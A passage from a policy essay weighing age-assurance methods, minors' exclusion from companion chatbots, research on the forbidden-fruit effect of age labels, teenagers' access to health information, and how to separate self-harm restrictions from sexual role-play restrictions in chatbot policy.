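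The parent-set flag misses more minors than a strict age check but treats fewer adults as minors. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and parents set the flag for 47 percent of the minors. That is probably optimistic, because 47 percent was the share of parents who said they used any control on a child's smartphone. The service would treat 53 minors as adults, compared with 12 at the miss rate reported for ChatGPT. It would treat almost no adults as minors, compared with 45 under the earlier assumption of a 5 percent false alarm rate.

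The flag looks better as an addition to age prediction than as a replacement. If the two methods failed independently, using both would leave about 6 of the 100 minors in the adult version, but in practice they would sometimes fail together. Lueks and colleagues point out that no form of age assurance stops an adult from setting up a device as their own and giving it to a child.

One standard for everyone avoids mistakes about age, but adults can lose a lot if it is strict, as happened in China. In July 2026 the Chinese government banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" (Sixth Tone, *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps (Stanciuc, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, 2026). One woman cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend (ABC News, *Chinese users of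 AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, 2026).

The People-First bill avoids this because it doesn't ban companions, but it also contains no specific rule against sexual role-play with minors. The threat of lawsuits would have to deter companies from allowing it. The bill could also get in the way of a teen mode. It restricts the use of personal data to shape a chatbot's replies, except for data the user gives the chatbot. Read literally, that might stop a company from using an account's age or hours of activity to decide which version someone gets.

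Data collected under any of these policies can remain after the company's plans for it have ended. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 raised the question of what would happen to millions of users' private conversations, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). The company announced in December that the buyer of its platform wouldn't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. It can keep that promise only for users it knows are minors, so the buyer would still receive the data of a 15-year-old who had signed up as an adult.

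### Whether an age limit makes a product more attractive

An age limit could backfire if it makes a product more appealing to the young people it is meant to deter. Psychologists call this the forbidden fruit effect.

In a 1996 experiment, Bushman and Stack showed 360 American college students short descriptions of twelve invented television films. Warning labels made the violent films more attractive. But *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) points out that Bushman and Stack printed the labels in capitals between asterisks. The students knew little else about the films, so the label could easily sway them.

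In 2009, Nije Bijvank and colleagues found a similar effect in children. They asked 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 to rate invented video games from written descriptions. According to HealthDay, children of all ages were more likely to want the games with restrictive age labels. Labels for violent content also made games more attractive, especially to boys. Fox News reported that the violence labels had a stronger effect on children who tended to resist rules.

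Gosselt and colleagues suspected that these results depended on the artificial materials. They showed 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the full covers of real but little-known games and DVDs, with age and content symbols at their normal size. The pupils rated the attractiveness of each product on a ten-point scale.

| Age symbol on the cover | Average attractiveness |
|---|---|
| None | 6.00 |
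| Pupil old enough | 6.02 |
| Pupil too young | 6.01 |

The age symbols made no measurable difference, even among the 270 pupils who scored high on both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking. Content warnings made the products slightly less attractive to the younger group, lowering their average score from 6.45 to 6.12. Some pupils may have overlooked the symbols, but the lower score suggests that at least the younger ones noticed the warnings.

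A smaller Belgian study, *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?* (Decock and Van Looy, 2011), also used realistic covers and still found that labels made them more attractive to minors, though not to adults. The 20 minors and 21 adults chose between pairs of invented game covers. But each participant made 240 choices among the same six covers with different labels, so the labels would have been hard to ignore.

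These studies suggest that a conspicuous restriction can attract young people when they have little other information, but that a small symbol on a normal cover probably doesn't. The average effect was modest even in the earlier research. Gosselt and colleagues cite a pooled analysis that found an effect size of 0.25 for males and 0.003 for females.

None of these experiments tested a chatbot or took away something the participants already had, so they could underestimate how strongly minors react to being excluded. The usual explanation for the effect is that people want to regain a freedom they feel they are losing. A teenager who has talked to the same character every day for a year loses much more when the service closes the chat than a child who sees "16" on a DVD.

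Studies of age labels may also overestimate how much a quiet teen mode would make restricted content more appealing. A teenager whose chatbot simply declines romantic role-play sees no label when deciding what to ask for. But if the company advertises an "adult mode" that writes erotica, the name works much like an 18 symbol and also tells teenagers what they are missing. Companies could test this by showing teenagers different explanations for the same refusal and measuring how many then try to change their stated age.

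The studies also measured what young people wanted, not whether they got it. An age limit that makes a chatbot slightly more attractive can still reduce use if the limit is hard to get around.

### Where excluded minors go

No public figures seem to show where Character.AI's roughly two million under-18 users went, but some probably stayed. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people used the service, called its enforcement of age limits weak and noted that, anecdotally, young people still got in.

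Evidence from other services is mixed on whether age restrictions push users elsewhere. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) found that Australian children covered by the social media age limit mostly stayed on the same services, which fits the small drop in use that Australia's regulator measured. But Tech Policy Press reported that when American states and Britain required age checks for pornography, some users moved to sites that ignored the rules. The pornography figures include adults, so they don't show how many minors moved.

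The difference may depend on how easily people can replace a service. Teenagers go on Instagram because their friends are there, so moving alone to another site would defeat the purpose. Pornography sites are easier to replace. Companion chatbots seem closer to pornography sites, since a teenager can start talking to a new character without persuading friends to follow. But some users are attached to a particular character and its memories, which a new app wouldn't fully replace.

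The benefit of excluding teenagers could disappear if even a moderate share of them moved to less protected services. Suppose an unprotected companion app is three times as risky for a teenager as a well-designed teen mode, and teenagers who stop using chatbots face none of this risk. Excluding teenagers would then increase total harm if more than a third of them moved to the unprotected app. If the original service has no working teen mode and is just as dangerous as the alternatives, exclusion can't increase harm in this way.

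How the chatbot refuses may also affect whether teenagers leave. Vaishnavi J warns that a teenager who admits to being lonely and gets a flat refusal may look for comfort somewhere riskier. A reply that declines the romance but addresses the loneliness with care gives the teenager a reason to stay.

### A teenager's right to information

*How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), an article in The Week by researchers who studied young Character.AI users, argues that the platform's exclusion of minors also ended creative and expressive uses. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one person said that trying different pronouns with a chatbot had helped them understand their gender. Another practiced romantic conversations before telling a crush how they felt. A third had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were still a minor. Reddit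 users aren't typical teenagers, and the researchers had to infer their ages, but these are plausible examples of what a ban takes away.

Many young people also ask chatbots for advice they don't ask adults for. In a *JAMA Pediatrics* survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, 19.2 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3 percent of those had told no one (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health*). *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes another survey in which many young people had turned to chatbots after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones. A filter that blocked every mention of sex could block a 14-year-old's question about how to report an adult who asked for pictures.

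Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, children have a right to seek and receive information, and governments should ensure access to material that promotes children's physical and mental health. The United States hasn't ratified the convention, but ITIF makes a similar argument there, pointing out that teenagers may ask about health, relationships or LGBTQ+ identity in private because they don't feel safe raising these subjects at home. This is also a reason to be careful with a parent-set flag, since the teenager may be afraid of the parent who controls it.

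People who put safety first reply that children can get information without a simulated friend. Under the same UN convention, governments should encourage guidelines that protect children from harmful material. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media said in a presentation that the group rates several popular companion platforms "Unacceptable" for anyone under 18. In its assessment of Character.AI, the group acknowledges that a companion might ease loneliness but says the evidence for this is shaky. It also warns of attachments that could interfere with human relationships. The Reddit posts support part of that concern, since some users gave up sleep and schoolwork, and one had a panic attack when a service went down.

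This reply is convincing for companion apps but much less convincing for general chatbots. A teenager who can't have an AI boyfriend can still ask another chatbot about contraception. Excluding minors from general chatbots would remove both options and affect far more people. A law that bars minors only from companions can also cut off that information if it defines companions too broadly, or if a company blocks everything related to sex to avoid the risk. ITIF asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation would count as a "sexual conversation". A good rule would make that explicit and protect factual questions about health and identity.

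Any exclusion should also give existing users time to adjust. Public Citizen recommends closing companions to new young users while winding down access for those who already depend on them. Character.AI gave its young users 27 days, with a two-hour daily limit at first. That was better than cutting them off overnight, but probably too short for a teenager who relied on a character for support.

### Two harms that need different policies

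A legislature or company can choose among these policies separately for each thing a chatbot does. Restricting instructions for self-harm, for example, benefits adults in a crisis as much as teenagers, while restricting sexual role-play mostly deprives adults of something they may lawfully choose.

Suppose a service has 900 adults and 100 minors, and its age check again classifies 12 percent of minors as adults and 5 percent of adults as minors. One percent of each group, 10 people in all, would ask for self-harm instructions during a crisis. Another 200 adults and 20 minors would ask for sexual role-play. The model always follows whatever restriction applies.

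| Where the restriction applies | People in crisis who could get self-harm instructions | Minors who could get sexual role-play | Adults denied sexual role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Teen mode only | About 9 | 2 to 8 | 10 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 200 |

A self-harm restriction that applied only in teen mode would protect about one of the ten people in crisis, because nine are adults and the age check misses some minors. If the restriction applied to everyone, a nurse or novelist might have to look elsewhere for certain details, but that drawback seems small by comparison.

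For sexual role-play, the outcome depends almost entirely on the age check. The check keeps the feature from 18 of the 20 minors if minors who want it are no more likely than others to get past the check, or from 12 if the minors it misses account for 40 percent of minors' demand. Ten adults lose access until they prove their age. Without a check, the company has to either expose all 20 minors to the feature or refuse it to all 200 adults.

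An app that offers little except sexual role-play has no useful teen version, so it should exclude minors. If the maker of a general chatbot can't check ages reliably, it has good reason to leave sexual role-play out for everyone, even though some adults will then go to services with weaker protections.
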